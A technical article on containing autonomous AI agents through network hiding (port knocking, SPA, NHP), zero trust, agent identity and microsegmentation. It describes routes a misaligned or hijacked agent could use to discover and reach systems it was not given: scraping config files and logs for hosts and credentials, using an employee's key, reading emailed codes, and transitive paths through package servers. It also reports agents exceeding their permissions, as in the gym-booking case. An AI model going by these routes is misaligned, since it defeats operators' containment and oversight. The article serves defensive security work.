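# Network hiding, restricted access and moving target defense as containment for autonomous AI agents

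## What an agent inside a network can find and reach

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands and calling tools. Organisations increasingly run agents on their own networks to fix software, sort support tickets or handle purchase approvals. This work requires access to internal systems, which an agent can misuse because its own aims have gone wrong or because an attacker has taken it over. Network containment is meant to limit the damage by restricting what the agent can find and connect to. Security engineers originally built the main techniques (network hiding, zero trust, capability-based access and moving target defense) to stop human intruders, and it is not obvious how well each works against a program that has a valid login from the start.

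### Addresses, ports and scans

A computer on a network is called a host. Each host has an IP address, a number that other machines use to send it data. People rarely type these numbers, because the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as "payroll.example.internal" into them. One host can run several services, such as a database and a web server, and each service listens on its own numbered port. To use a service, a program needs both the address and the port. A program that has neither can scan, which means trying addresses and ports one after another and recording any responses.

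An agent scanning a network can find hosts without proving who it is. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web and database traffic, a connection begins with a short request. If a service is listening on the port, the host sends an acknowledgement. If nothing is listening, the host sends a reset, as required by *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, a standard from the IETF, the body that sets the internet's technical standards. Either reply reveals that there is a host at that address. If the service has a password prompt, it appears only after the connection is open.

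A firewall discards traffic its rules do not allow, usually without replying. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics*, part of the manual for a widely used scanning tool, classes a port as "filtered", rather than open or closed, when a firewall discards the probes sent to it. Nmap scans 1,000 ports on a host by default, and when a probe gets no reply, it retries several times in case congestion caused the loss, which slows the scan dramatically. The manual also notes that the same port can appear open to a scanner on the target's own network and filtered to one across the internet.

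That difference arises because traditional network design puts most of the defenses at the perimeter, the boundary between an organisation's own network and the outside. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) write that users who log in to the internal network get access to a broad collection of resources, and that once attackers breach the perimeter, "further lateral movement is unhindered". Lateral movement means going from one system to the next inside a network. Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and are then all trusted to the same degree in the boarding area.

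MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of techniques from real intrusions. Its entry *Remote System Discovery* (2017) records that the group behind the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply could see the grid's operational systems from the ordinary office network. Some machines also advertise their services to the local network, as Apple computers do through Bonjour. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Network Service Discovery* (2017), an intruder can use a single query to find the machines advertising remote login.

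### Why an agent starts inside

Unlike an outside attacker, an agent at work does not have to get past the network perimeter. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) as a model with tools, external data sources, memory, and privileges to act on other systems. The agent has to run on some machine, which is normally on the internal network or connected to it.

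Agents often hold credentials that give them broad access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent identity, describes users who give agents their own passwords, and developers who give agents long-lived API keys (strings that a program presents to a service in place of a password) because this is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Such a key works for anyone who has a copy, because it does not prove who is using it. Many agents also run on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. Such an agent can impersonate the employee and open whatever the employee can. A human intruder would have to use phishing or exploit a flaw to get the same access.

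### Misaligned and compromised agents

A misaligned agent pursues aims its operator did not intend, with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also describes a small real case from August 2026, reported by ABC News. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got what they had asked for, but had not approved these steps, and the assistant could not reverse them.

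A compromised agent is one that an outsider steers. In the best-known method, which NIST calls agent hijacking, an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent is likely to read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent acts on them. In a request for information on agent security, US officials similarly distinguished attacks on a model, and backdoors planted in it, from "uncompromised models" that still pursue misaligned objectives (Federal Register, 2026).

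The distinction matters less for network controls than one might expect. A server that receives a connection request gets an address, a port and perhaps a credential, none of which shows whose purpose the request serves. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that both kinds of agent can operate under valid credentials for long periods, altering records or copying data out in ways that "appear legitimate". A firewall rule that keeps an agent away from the payroll database works whatever the agent's reason for trying to reach it. The six agencies accordingly recommend isolating agents that behave "unexpectedly or maliciously", and advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks.

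Defenses against outside attackers and against misaligned agents overlap only partly. An outsider who wants to steal data through an agent has to get the data out, so limits on egress (traffic that leaves a network) hinder this attacker more than they hinder a misaligned agent whose goal lies entirely inside the network. Filtering planted instructions out of what an agent reads may prevent a hijacking, but it does not stop an agent that is misaligned without being hijacked.

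### Discovery and reach

Discovery means learning that a host, service, account or piece of data exists and where it is. Reach is the set of systems an agent can exchange data with or act on. An agent can have either without the other.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs in its billing software. The agent has access to the source code repository, a package server from which it downloads the libraries the code depends on, and an issue tracker where staff and customers report bugs. The company also has a payroll database that the agent has no reason to use.

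While working on a bug, the agent opens an old configuration file in the repository and finds the name of the payroll database, because billing and payroll once shared a monthly report. The agent has discovered the database, but cannot reach it directly if a firewall drops all traffic from the agent's machine to it. A forgotten test server on the agent's own network segment would accept a connection immediately, but no file mentions it and the agent has never scanned the network. The agent can reach this server but has not discovered it, so the company is safe only as long as the agent does not look for it.

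An agent can also reach systems well beyond the permitted list. The package server usually gets its libraries from the internet, so if the agent can make it fetch an address of the agent's choosing, the agent has an internet connection that nobody meant to give it. A route to a forbidden system through one or more permitted ones is called a transitive path. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes supposedly isolated models that got online through such a package server.

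The issue tracker carries a different risk because any customer who files a bug report can put text in front of the agent. If an outsider hijacks the agent, the tracker is a likely starting point. The company can't cut off the agent's access to it, because the agent needs the bug reports to know what to fix.

### Learning about systems without scanning

Scanning produces many connection attempts in a short time, and the detection advice in MITRE ATT&CK is largely to watch for that pattern. But a coding agent seldom needs to scan, because much of its ordinary work is reading material in which people have written down where hosts and services are.

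- Configuration files list the databases and services that a program uses. The operating system keeps similar records of its own: the hosts file pairs names with addresses, and a file called known_hosts stores machines to which a user has connected over SSH, a remote login protocol. The malware Kinsing reads both.
- Source code contains addresses that developers typed in directly, along with test scripts that call internal services. The repository's history usually preserves the ones that developers later deleted.
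- DNS turns a guessed name into an address, and the name itself often gives away what a machine is for. Recent lookups stay in a cache on the local machine. Many organisations also run Active Directory, Microsoft's register of users and computers, which intruders regularly query for a list of hosts. The group behind the SolarWinds compromise used a tool called AdFind to enumerate systems.
- Logs show which machines talk to each other. One espionage group, Earth Lusca, pulled addresses out of the Windows record of successful logins.
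- Documentation, such as internal wikis and instructions for handling outages, explains what each system does and who depends on it. A port scan cannot supply that. Many agents have a search index over exactly these documents.

According to the MITRE ATT&CK entry that lists these intrusions, finding remote systems in this way "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls" because it relies on ordinary features of the system. To counter service scanning, the catalogue recommends closing unneeded ports, blocking scans and dividing the network. Even if a company hides its payroll database from every scanner, the agent may still learn of it from a configuration file. Limiting discovery therefore means reviewing what the agent can read as well as restricting what the network reveals to scans, and the review is probably more tedious.

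The same files may also contain credentials that let the agent reach more systems. NIST notes that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. It adds that agents, which may try several routes to a goal, can come across orphaned credentials and use them to gain further privileges. In the coding example, the payroll database's password may well be on the line after its name, which would leave only the firewall to block the agent. MITRE records that the intruders in a breach of Mexican government systems used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to help match stolen credentials to the systems they belonged to.

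### What containment covers

Containing an agent means limiting what it can discover, what it can reach, and how long it can try to find or reach more before someone notices. Rose and colleagues cover the first two with the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the rights its task requires. They apply it to what a user can see as well as what a user can access.

A barrier that only delays an agent is useful if people use the delay. A control that stretches an hour of searching into a week helps a company that checks its alerts daily, but does very little for one that reviews its logs once a quarter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which makes delay more valuable but harder to achieve.

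Containment does not prevent harm that an agent does with access it was properly given. Network controls would not stop the coding agent from writing a hidden flaw into the billing software, because writing that software is its job. SecurityWeek noted that zero trust has the same limit with human insiders, who can still reach everything their valid credentials allow. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure and distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which the agent defeats the controls. Its example comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without leaving their sandbox, the closed environment set up to hold them.

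How much counts as authority failure depends partly on how carefully the operator sets the agent's permissions. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. If the operator had withheld write access to the logs, the second request would have failed and the episode would count as a containment success. Narrower permissions cannot prevent the coding agent's hidden flaw, because that agent needs permission to change the billing code in order to fix it.

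Four kinds of control can limit what an agent inside a network finds and reaches. Network hiding makes a service ignore callers until they prove their identity, so a scan doesn't reveal it. Zero trust checks each request against identity and policy, wherever it comes from, and is often combined with microsegmentation, which divides the network so finely that each workload can contact only the few systems it needs. Capability-based access replaces a general login with unforgeable references, each granting a specific right to one resource. Moving target defense changes addresses, software or hosts over time, so that what an agent has learned about the network goes out of date.

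## Hiding services until the caller proves its identity

Network hiding uses a firewall that drops every packet to a service until the caller proves its identity, then opens a path for that caller. The three generations of the technique are port knocking, single packet authorization and the Network-infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP). NHP's developers promote it as a defense against AI attackers in particular, but its effect on an agent already inside the network depends mostly on whether the agent can use a key.

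### Port knocking

A host that hides its services still needs a way to identify its own users. In *Port Knocking*, Krzywinski (2003) proposed using failed connection attempts as the signal. The firewall drops all traffic but logs each attempt. To log in, a user tries a sequence of ports, for example 102, 100, 100 and 103. A program on the host detects this sequence in the log and opens port 22, which SSH uses, to the address the attempts came from. Another sequence closes the port.

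Four knocks on ten ports allow only 10,000 sequences, and anyone watching the traffic can copy the right one. Krzywinski therefore described an encrypted version. The client uses a key it shares with the host to encrypt its IP address, the requested port, a time limit and a checksum. It sends the result as eight knocks on ports between 745 and 1000. The host decrypts the sequence and opens the port only if the checksum is correct.

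Rash (2006), in *Single Packet Authorization with fwknop*, described several weaknesses of port knocking. A port number is 16 bits long, so each knock carries two bytes, and a 128-bit encrypted block takes eight packets. Packets sent in quick succession can arrive out of order, and the host doesn't acknowledge them, so the client has to wait about half a second between knocks. The shortest encrypted message therefore takes four seconds to send, and one of 100 bytes takes 25 seconds. An attacker can disrupt a sequence by forging a single extra packet from the client's address. Intrusion detection systems also tend to raise alarms, because a series of knocks looks like a port scan.

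The most serious fault of port knocking was its vulnerability to replay, in which an attacker records a valid sequence and sends it again. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to understand the message to resend it. Including the client's address in the message helps only if the attacker has a different address. With network address translation (NAT), all the machines behind a router share one public address, so an attacker on the client's local network could replay the knock and get the same access. Port knocking schemes could prevent this by changing the sequence each time, but then the client and host had to keep track of which sequence came next, which became awkward with many users.

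### Single packet authorization

Single packet authorization (SPA) puts the whole message in the body of one packet, which can hold far more than the two bytes in a port number. Rash's program fwknop, which first supported SPA in 2005, sends 16 bytes of random data, the username, the time, the software version, the access the user wants and a checksum. The client encrypts this with a key it shares with the server. The server needs no open port to receive the packet, because it copies traffic off the network connection before the firewall discards it.

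The server decrypts the message, verifies the checksum and confirms that the user is allowed the requested access. It also compares a hash (a short digest) of the message with the hashes of all valid messages it has received. The random data in each genuine message makes it unique, so a repeated hash means a replay, which the server logs and ignores.

In Rash's example, the server then opens port 22 to the client's address for ten seconds. The firewall lets existing connections continue after that, so the user can stay logged in. But during those ten seconds, any other machine that shares the client's public address can connect without sending its own authorization packet.

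The Cloud Security Alliance's *Stealth Mode SDP for Zero Trust Network Infrastructure* (2026), the main publication in favour of NHP, lists problems that SPA left unsolved. Shared secrets are hard to manage across many users and devices. The client never learns whether the server accepted its packet, so it has to keep trying to connect. The same machine usually decrypts the packets and guards the service, which limits how many clients it can handle. The alliance also lists replay attacks, but only for faulty implementations, and fwknop had dealt with them by 2006. The point about shared secrets is also weaker than it looks, because Rash's *fwknop Features* lists public-key encryption as an option.

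### The software-defined perimeter

With fwknop, an administrator has to set up keys and rules on each server. A software-defined perimeter (SDP) keeps SPA but adds a central controller that manages access to many servers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the first SDP specification in 2014 and the second in 2022. It credits the idea partly to classified networks in the US Department of Defense, where users had to authenticate at a gateway before they could see any server.

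The Cloud Security Alliance's *Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Specification 2.0* (2021), a review draft, divides an SDP into three components. The initiating host is the machine that wants access. The accepting host is the service, or a gateway in front of it. The controller holds the access policy. Mavroudis's *Zero-Trust Network Access (ZTNA)* (2024) treats SDP as one way to build zero trust, with the controller as the policy decision point and the gateway as the enforcement point.

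At first the accepting host ignores everyone except the controller. The initiating host logs in to the controller, which determines which accepting hosts it may contact, tells those hosts to expect a connection from it, and sends it the list. The initiating host then sends an SPA packet to each accepting host and opens an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. The initiating host can be a program as well as a person's computer, so an AI agent could have its own identity in such a system.

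Under the specification, hiding also helps detect attacks. A legitimate caller always sends an SPA packet first, so the accepting host should treat any other first packet as an attack. An agent that sent one ordinary probe to a hidden service could trigger an alarm, whereas scan detectors usually wait for many probes. This works best over UDP, which sends packets without setting up a connection. SPA can also run over TCP, but then the server has to keep a port open to everyone, and a scanner can find that port.

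### How an NHP exchange works

NHP replaces the SPA packet with an exchange between a client, a server and an access controller. *Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol* (Chen, 2026) calls the client software an "NHP-Agent", but the term is unrelated to AI. Each client has its own private key, and the server stores only the matching public key, so someone who steals the server's records cannot use them to impersonate clients. The access controller sits near the services and controls the firewall. It can run on a different machine from the server, and an organisation can add more servers or controllers as the number of clients grows.

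Chen's draft of April 2026 describes the exchange as follows:

1. The client sends the server an encrypted knock with a user ID, a device ID, a hash that attests to the state of the device, and a list of the resources it wants.
2. The server checks the encryption and asks the organisation's identity system whether to allow the request.
3. The identity system replies with the permissions it grants and the terms of the session.
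4. The server tells the access controller to open a path from the client's address to the resource until a stated time.
5. The access controller changes its firewall rules and confirms that it has done so.
6. The server sends the client an access token, the address of the access controller and the expiry time.
7. The client presents the token to the access controller and connects to the service.
8. When the session expires, the access controller closes the path.

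Outside these sessions, the access controller applies default-deny, blocking all traffic to the services it guards unless a rule allows it. It also reports each access to the server, which gives the organisation a log tied to identities as well as IP addresses.

Every message carries the time its sender created it. Chen recommends a tolerance of 60 seconds, so a server would reject a knock whose timestamp is more than a minute off its own clock. A tighter limit would shut out clients whose clocks are wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance gives five minutes as an example of a suitable tolerance. Each message also includes a number its sender uses only once, so the server can recognise a second copy that arrives within the tolerance.

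Chen recommends that sessions last four hours by default. The server can revoke a session sooner, and the token is valid only for the same identity at the same IP address. Four hours is convenient for an employee, but it is a long time for an agent that can send thousands of requests a minute. A shorter limit would not help much, because the client can knock again as soon as a session ends, and Chen says the handshake typically takes under 10 milliseconds on a local network. Expiry matters mainly when someone has withdrawn the client's permission during the session.

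NHP can also hide the names of protected services, which have no public DNS records. A program called StealthDNS handles lookups on the client's machine. When an application asks for a protected name, StealthDNS sends a knock and returns an address only if the knock succeeds. An unauthorized client gets NXDOMAIN, the standard DNS reply for a name that does not exist, so guessing "payroll.example.internal" would not confirm that the company has such a host.

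### NHP's standing

NHP is still a proposal. Chen's text is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF has not endorsed and allows others to cite only as work in progress. Discussion takes place on a mailing list that the IETF (2026) announced in April as a "non-WG" list, meaning it belongs to no working group. The draft was due to expire on 25 October 2026, and no newer version seems to have replaced it. An earlier draft, Chen's *Network infrastructure Hiding Protocol* (2025), has also expired.

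The other main document is the Cloud Security Alliance's publication of February 2026. Chen contributed to the alliance's SDP specification and based the draft partly on the February publication, so the publication is not independent support. The two texts also differ on basic details. Chen gives the message header as 32 bytes, while the alliance specifies 160 or 224, so a client built from one text could not communicate with a server built from the other. Chen lists "full production support" on Linux for OpenNHP, the open-source version of the protocol, but the alliance rated the same software, then at version 0.6.0, as "early stage". Neither document reports an attempt to attack NHP, whereas human attackers have tried to break software-defined perimeters in public contests.

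### How invisible a hidden service is

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Zero Trust Needs to Start at the Session Layer* (2026) argues for NHP with the slogan "No authentication, no visibility. No visibility, no attack surface." The first sentence is largely true of port scans. A scanner without a key gets no reply from the service, so it cannot identify the software or check it for known flaws.

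This protection has become more valuable as AI has made attacks cheaper. In its February publication, the alliance cites a 2025 report that AI systems can write a working exploit for a newly published flaw in 10 to 15 minutes for about $1. Many exploits need a connection to the service but no login, so an attacker who cannot connect cannot use them. The alliance gives the 2025 attacks on Oracle's E-Business Suite as an example of attacks that needed no login.

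Hiding a service is easier than hiding the fact that something is hidden. Vasserman, Hopper and colleagues, in *SILENTKNOCK*, a paper from 2007, argued that all existing port knocking schemes failed to conceal that they were in use. They proposed a mathematical test with two imaginary worlds. In the hidden world, client and server use the real knocking scheme. In the plausible world they use ordinary TCP, but the server has some separate, unseen way of knowing which connections come from the client, and ignores all others. An attacker A can watch traffic, send packets to both sides, and finally output 1 or 0 as a guess about which world it is in. Its advantage is

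$$\text{Adv}(A) = \Pr[A = 1 \text{ in the hidden world}] - \Pr[A = 1 \text{ in the plausible world}]$$

The scheme is secure if this number stays below a small limit for every attacker with a given amount of computing time and a given number of packets. Vasserman and colleagues met this standard by hiding a keyed authentication code in parts of the TCP connection request that look random anyway, which added about 150 microseconds to each connection. The attacker in their model can still see authorized clients connecting and tell that the server somehow recognizes them.

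NHP is much easier to notice. Its knocks are separate messages to a dedicated server, and every client needs that server's address, which it gets from a configuration file or from DNS. Chen recommends a handshake called XX by default, in which the client's first message contains only a newly generated public key and the server must respond before the client identifies itself. A stranger who knows the protocol could apparently get an answer from the NHP server this way, but not from the services it protects. OpenNHP instead uses a handshake called K, in which the first message proves the client's identity. The alliance notes that K gives weaker forward secrecy, so someone who steals a long-term key has a better chance of decrypting traffic recorded earlier.

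An agent inside the network has other ways to learn about a hidden service. If it can observe traffic, it can see the addresses that authorized clients connect to, even when it cannot read what they send. On a shared computer, it may be able to list open connections. Machines on the same local segment normally answer requests for their hardware address, which can reveal a host even if none of its ports respond. Hiding a service also does not remove references to its host from configuration files, wikis and logs.

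### Agents with and without a key

Suppose the company with the coding agent puts its payroll database behind NHP and gives the agent no key. The agent still finds the database's name in the old configuration file, but a lookup returns NXDOMAIN. Even if the file also contains the database's IP address, the agent gets no reply when it tries to connect. Because the agent can't reach the database, it can't log in with the payroll password from the file or exploit a flaw in the database software.

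An ordinary firewall rule against the agent's machine would protect this one database equally well. The advantage of NHP is that nobody has to think of each rule in advance, since the access controller blocks everything by default. But it blocks only traffic to services placed behind it. The alliance's article lists "forgotten test services" among the exposures that NHP addresses, yet a company that has forgotten a test server has probably not put an access controller in front of it. Unless a controller guards the whole segment, the forgotten server next to the coding agent would still accept connections.

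If the agent has a key, NHP does little to restrict what it does within that key's permissions. The threats Chen says NHP does not protect against include "compromised endpoints with valid credentials", "insider threats with legitimate access", and attacks made after the server has granted access. These exclusions cover both a hijacked agent and a misaligned one. The coding agent would have permission to reach every system it needs for its work.

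A key might even make discovery easier. NHP lets a client request a list of resources, and the Cloud Security Alliance describes the reply as information about the protected resources that the server manages. If the server doesn't limit the list to what that client may use, the agent could learn more from one legitimate request than from a long scan.

An agent can also gain access through someone else's key. The firewall opens a path for an IP address, and an agent on an employee's laptop has the same address as the employee. StealthDNS requires no changes to applications, so any program on the laptop that looks up a protected name could trigger a knock in the employee's name. Checking the device would not catch this, because the knock does come from the employee's laptop. Keeping the private key in secure hardware, as Chen recommends where possible, would stop the agent from copying the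 key but not necessarily from using it.

The alliance recognises a version of this problem for clients behind NAT, and recommends an extra token that the client exchanges directly with the service. A company could also run the agent on a separate machine with its own address and a key with few permissions, or require FIDO sign-in, where the user confirms a request with a fingerprint or a hardware key. But Chen allows emailed codes as a fallback when FIDO fails, and an agent that handles the employee's email could read them.

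### Flaws in the hiding software

Software that hides services has to process packets from unauthenticated callers, often with enough privilege to change the firewall. Vasserman and colleagues pointed out that on most operating systems, an attacker who could run code through a flaw in such a program would control the whole host. Even a crash can keep everyone from logging in if the system then blocks all connections, a danger Krzywinski had also warned about. If the system instead allows all connections, an ordinary port scan can find the services again.

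Encryption is easy to get wrong too. Arch Linux's *FWKNOP(8)*, a manual page for Rash's program, strongly recommends turning on an optional feature that adds a keyed authentication code to each SPA packet. One reason is the padding oracle attack, in which an attacker sends altered versions of an encrypted message and works out its contents from how the server reacts to each one.

The April draft of NHP has a possible weakness. The timestamp is in the message header, outside the encrypted part, and the only protection the draft specifies for the header is a CRC-16 checksum. The checksum catches transmission errors, but an attacker who changes the timestamp can recalculate it. Unless the software also protects the header cryptographically, an attacker could put a new timestamp on an old knock, and the server would detect the replay only if it still had the message's one-time number stored.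 The alliance's version avoids this by encrypting the timestamp and adding a keyed code over the header. OpenNHP is written in Go, which prevents many memory errors but not flaws in the protocol.

The NHP server is also a single point of control. According to the alliance, an attacker who took it over could obtain the gateways' addresses and manipulate access decisions. The alliance's preferred method of issuing keys adds a second such point, a central key generator that can access clients' private keys. The alliance recommends isolating the NHP server and requiring multifactor authentication for administrators. Those precautions would not be enough if the company assigned an AI agent to administer the server, because the agent could open paths for itself.

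## Checking every request and dividing the network

Network hiding does little to restrict a caller that has a valid key. Zero trust also checks what the caller requests, and microsegmentation reduces the number of systems the caller can contact. These two measures together can limit an AI agent a good deal if the agent has its own identity and permissions that fit its task.

### The principles of zero trust

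The Jericho Forum publicised the idea behind zero trust in 2004, when it made the case against relying on a single defense around a large network. John Kindervag later coined the term while at the research firm Forrester. Rose and colleagues, who give this history, describe zero trust as a way to make accurate decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". A planner who assumes the network is compromised has already allowed for an agent that runs inside it.

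Their guide sets out seven tenets:

- Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
- A request from the office network has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside.
- Access covers one resource for one session. Permission to use the code repository does not carry over to the issue tracker.
- Policy is dynamic, so a decision can depend on the caller's identity, the state of its machine, the time and its past behaviour.
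- The organisation monitors all its machines and may refuse connections from those with known flaws.
- Authentication and authorization come before access, and again during a session if policy requires it.
- The organisation collects data about traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that few organisations will meet in full. The third tenet is also looser than it sounds, because it lets the check on a caller have happened only "sometime recently". That is reasonable for an employee who opens a few files an hour, but an agent can make thousands of requests after a single check.

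The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical attack on a system where an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The system checks the agent's permissions only once, at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, the agent keeps relying on the earlier approvals and calls sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the agencies recommend deciding centrally whether to allow each request and requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

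### The path of one request

A zero trust system separates the component that makes a decision from the one that carries it out. The policy decision point has two parts: a policy engine, which grants or denies access, and a policy administrator, which sets up or shuts down the connection. The policy enforcement point is a gateway between the caller and the resource. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes much the same sequence as Rose and colleagues. For a coding agent that wants to download source code, it would run as follows:

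1. The agent's request arrives at the enforcement point in front of the repository.
2. The enforcement point sends the decision point the agent's identity, the resource it wants, and details of its machine and connection.
3. The policy engine compares the request with the access rules. It can also consult other data, such as the machine's update status, threat reports and activity logs.
4. The engine grants or denies the request and logs the decision.
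5. If the engine grants it, the policy administrator creates any credential the session needs and instructs the enforcement point to open a path.
6. The enforcement point connects the agent to the repository and monitors the session. The administrator can end it at any time, for example after a time-out or a security alert.

The decision and enforcement points communicate over a control plane, a network separate from the data plane that carries ordinary traffic. The agent can contact the enforcement point but should have no route to the policy engine.

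An enforcement point can apply policy only to traffic that passes through it. A gateway in front of a single database can control access to that database. If the gateway is instead at the entrance to a data centre, it protects the systems inside as a group, and a caller that gets through may be able to see systems it has no right to use. Rose and colleagues therefore want enforcement points as close to each resource as possible, though some older systems can't work with a gateway of their own.

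One variant would help with agents on employees' laptops. Approved applications run in separate sandboxes, and the enforcement point refuses requests from any other program on the laptop. An agent outside those sandboxes could not use the employee's access just by running on the same laptop, which it could do with NHP.

The policy engine can reach its decision in several ways. It may have a list of criteria that the caller has to meet in full, or it may calculate a confidence score. In the simplest scoring rule, the engine grants access to resource $r$ if

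$$\sum_i w_i x_i > t_r$$

where $x_i$ is the rating from data source $i$, $w_i$ is the weight the organisation gives that source, and $t_r$ is the threshold for the resource. Sensitive resources have higher thresholds.

The engine may also judge each request alone or consider the caller's history. Rose and colleagues prefer the second approach, which they call contextual. In their example, the system sends an alert if a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day suddenly opens more than 100. History matters even more with agents, because a hijacked agent keeps the same credential, machine and software. Most of the ratings therefore stay the same, and only a change in the agent's behaviour can lower the score.

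### An identity for each agent

A policy engine can apply rules to an agent only if it can tell the agent apart from people and other programs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation keeps a registry of approved agents and denies access to any agent or key not in it.

One way to do this is workload identity, which identifies a running program by what it is and where it runs. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests SPIFFE, a framework for issuing such identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE checks facts about the program, such as the system account it runs under and the software package it came from. If they match an entry that an administrator created, SPIRE issues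 a certificate naming the program. The agent needs no stored password, so there is one less secret that could be exposed in a configuration file.

The certificate expires soon, perhaps after an hour, and SPIRE keeps replacing it while the program runs. A thief who copies both the certificate and its private key can use them only until that certificate expires. NIST also cites Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) as a defense against access token theft. With DPoP, the caller signs each request with a private key, and the server rejects any token sent without a matching signature.

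These measures protect the agent's credentials from other people, but they don't restrict the agent. A hijacked agent is still the same program on the same host, so SPIRE keeps renewing its certificate. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent has to prove it is running the expected, unmodified code. This would catch an attacker who replaced the agent's software, but probably not a hijacking through planted text, which leaves the code unchanged. Attestation also doesn't test whether the original model is misaligned. Short-lived credentials do make it easier to shut an agent out, because its access lapses soon after an administrator removes its entry.

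### Acting for a user or as itself

An agent that fixes bugs overnight acts as itself, under its own permissions. An agent that finds a contract for an employee acts on the employee's behalf, and the system should take both identities into account. A safe rule is to allow only what the user and the agent may each do:

$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

Suppose Alice can read contracts and approve payments, while the agent can read contracts and send email. When the agent acts for Alice, it can only read contracts, the one permission they share. If Bob has no right to read contracts, he can't have the agent read them for him.

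OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. With a suitable extension, the access token can name both Alice and the agent, so the log shows who asked and which program acted. If the agent logs in with Alice's password, the policy engine can't distinguish it from Alice, so it lets the agent approve payments, and the log attributes them to her.

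Permissions also need to shrink when one agent passes work to another. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry authorization details along a chain of people and agents so that each step gets only the permissions it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would ban agents from changing their own privileges. They would also ban agents from delegating work without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

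### Why a shared service account defeats the scheme

A service account is a login for programs, and companies often use one account for several of them. If a coding agent needs three services, a support agent needs four others, and a purchasing agent needs five more, an account shared by all three needs permission for all 12. Each agent then has access to all 12, so an attacker who hijacks the support agent through a customer's message can use the purchasing system.

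Closer inspection by the policy engine cannot fix this, because every request carries the same name. The engine can't determine what is normal for the coding agent when the account's history mixes three kinds of work. If staff notice something suspicious, the log doesn't show which agent did it, and disabling the account stops all three. A static key for the account adds to the risk, since anyone who steals it gets the combined permissions until someone changes it.

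NIST's guidance on agent identity is still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues plan to produce a practice guide with working examples, but their February paper consists mostly of questions, and they leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a conference talk, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre doing the work, has released a summary of the comments and is still accepting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence").

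### Dividing the network

Identity checks may not stop an agent from exploring the network. Rose and colleagues note that organisations relying mainly on identity often give every device basic network access and restrict only the resources. An intruder can still map the network. Microsegmentation limits this by removing connections that nobody needs. CISA notes that segment boundaries can follow an application's workflow instead of the physical layout, so a web server and its database may share a segment even if they are in different buildings.

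The place where the rules take effect makes a difference for an agent:

- Routers and network firewalls control only the traffic that passes through them. They may not see traffic between two machines on the same segment, so a forgotten test server next to the coding agent could remain within reach.
- Software on the agent's own machine can block that connection. However, an agent with administrator rights on the machine may be able to switch the software off.
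- A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can enforce rules from outside the virtual machine that the agent controls. This is probably the safest choice of the three, as long as the agent has no access to the hypervisor.

CISA advises an organisation writing these rules to choose a system, record what it communicates with, draft a policy and test it. The test can begin in permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them, so that a payroll run doesn't fail because someone forgot a connection it uses once a month. But recorded traffic shows what a system does, which may differ from what it should do. If an agent is already exploring the network during the test, staff could mistake its probes for legitimate connections missing from the policy and permit them.

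### Direct and transitive reach

The effect of segmentation is easier to measure if we treat the network as a directed graph. Each system is a node, and an edge from $u$ to $v$ means that the rules let $u$ open a connection to $v$. If $E$ is the set of edges, the direct reach of an agent $a$ is the set of systems it may contact itself:

$$D(a) = \{v : (a,v) \in E\}$$

Transitive reach also includes systems that the agent can get to through others. It depends on the set $X$ of systems that the agent can exploit or otherwise use as stepping stones. The transitive reach $R_X(a)$ contains every system, except $a$ itself, that has a path from $a$ whose intermediate nodes all belong to $X$. If $X$ is empty, transitive reach is the same as direct reach.

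In a flat network of 200 hosts, every host can contact every other, so a coding agent running on one of them has a direct reach of 199 hosts. If the company segments the network and allows the agent to contact only the code repository, the package server and the issue tracker, each on its own host, the agent's direct reach falls to three hosts.

However, the repository server also connects to 40 test machines, where it runs automated tests for all the company's developers. If the agent exploits the repository server, it can reach those machines too:

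$$|R_X(a)| = 3 + 40 = 43$$

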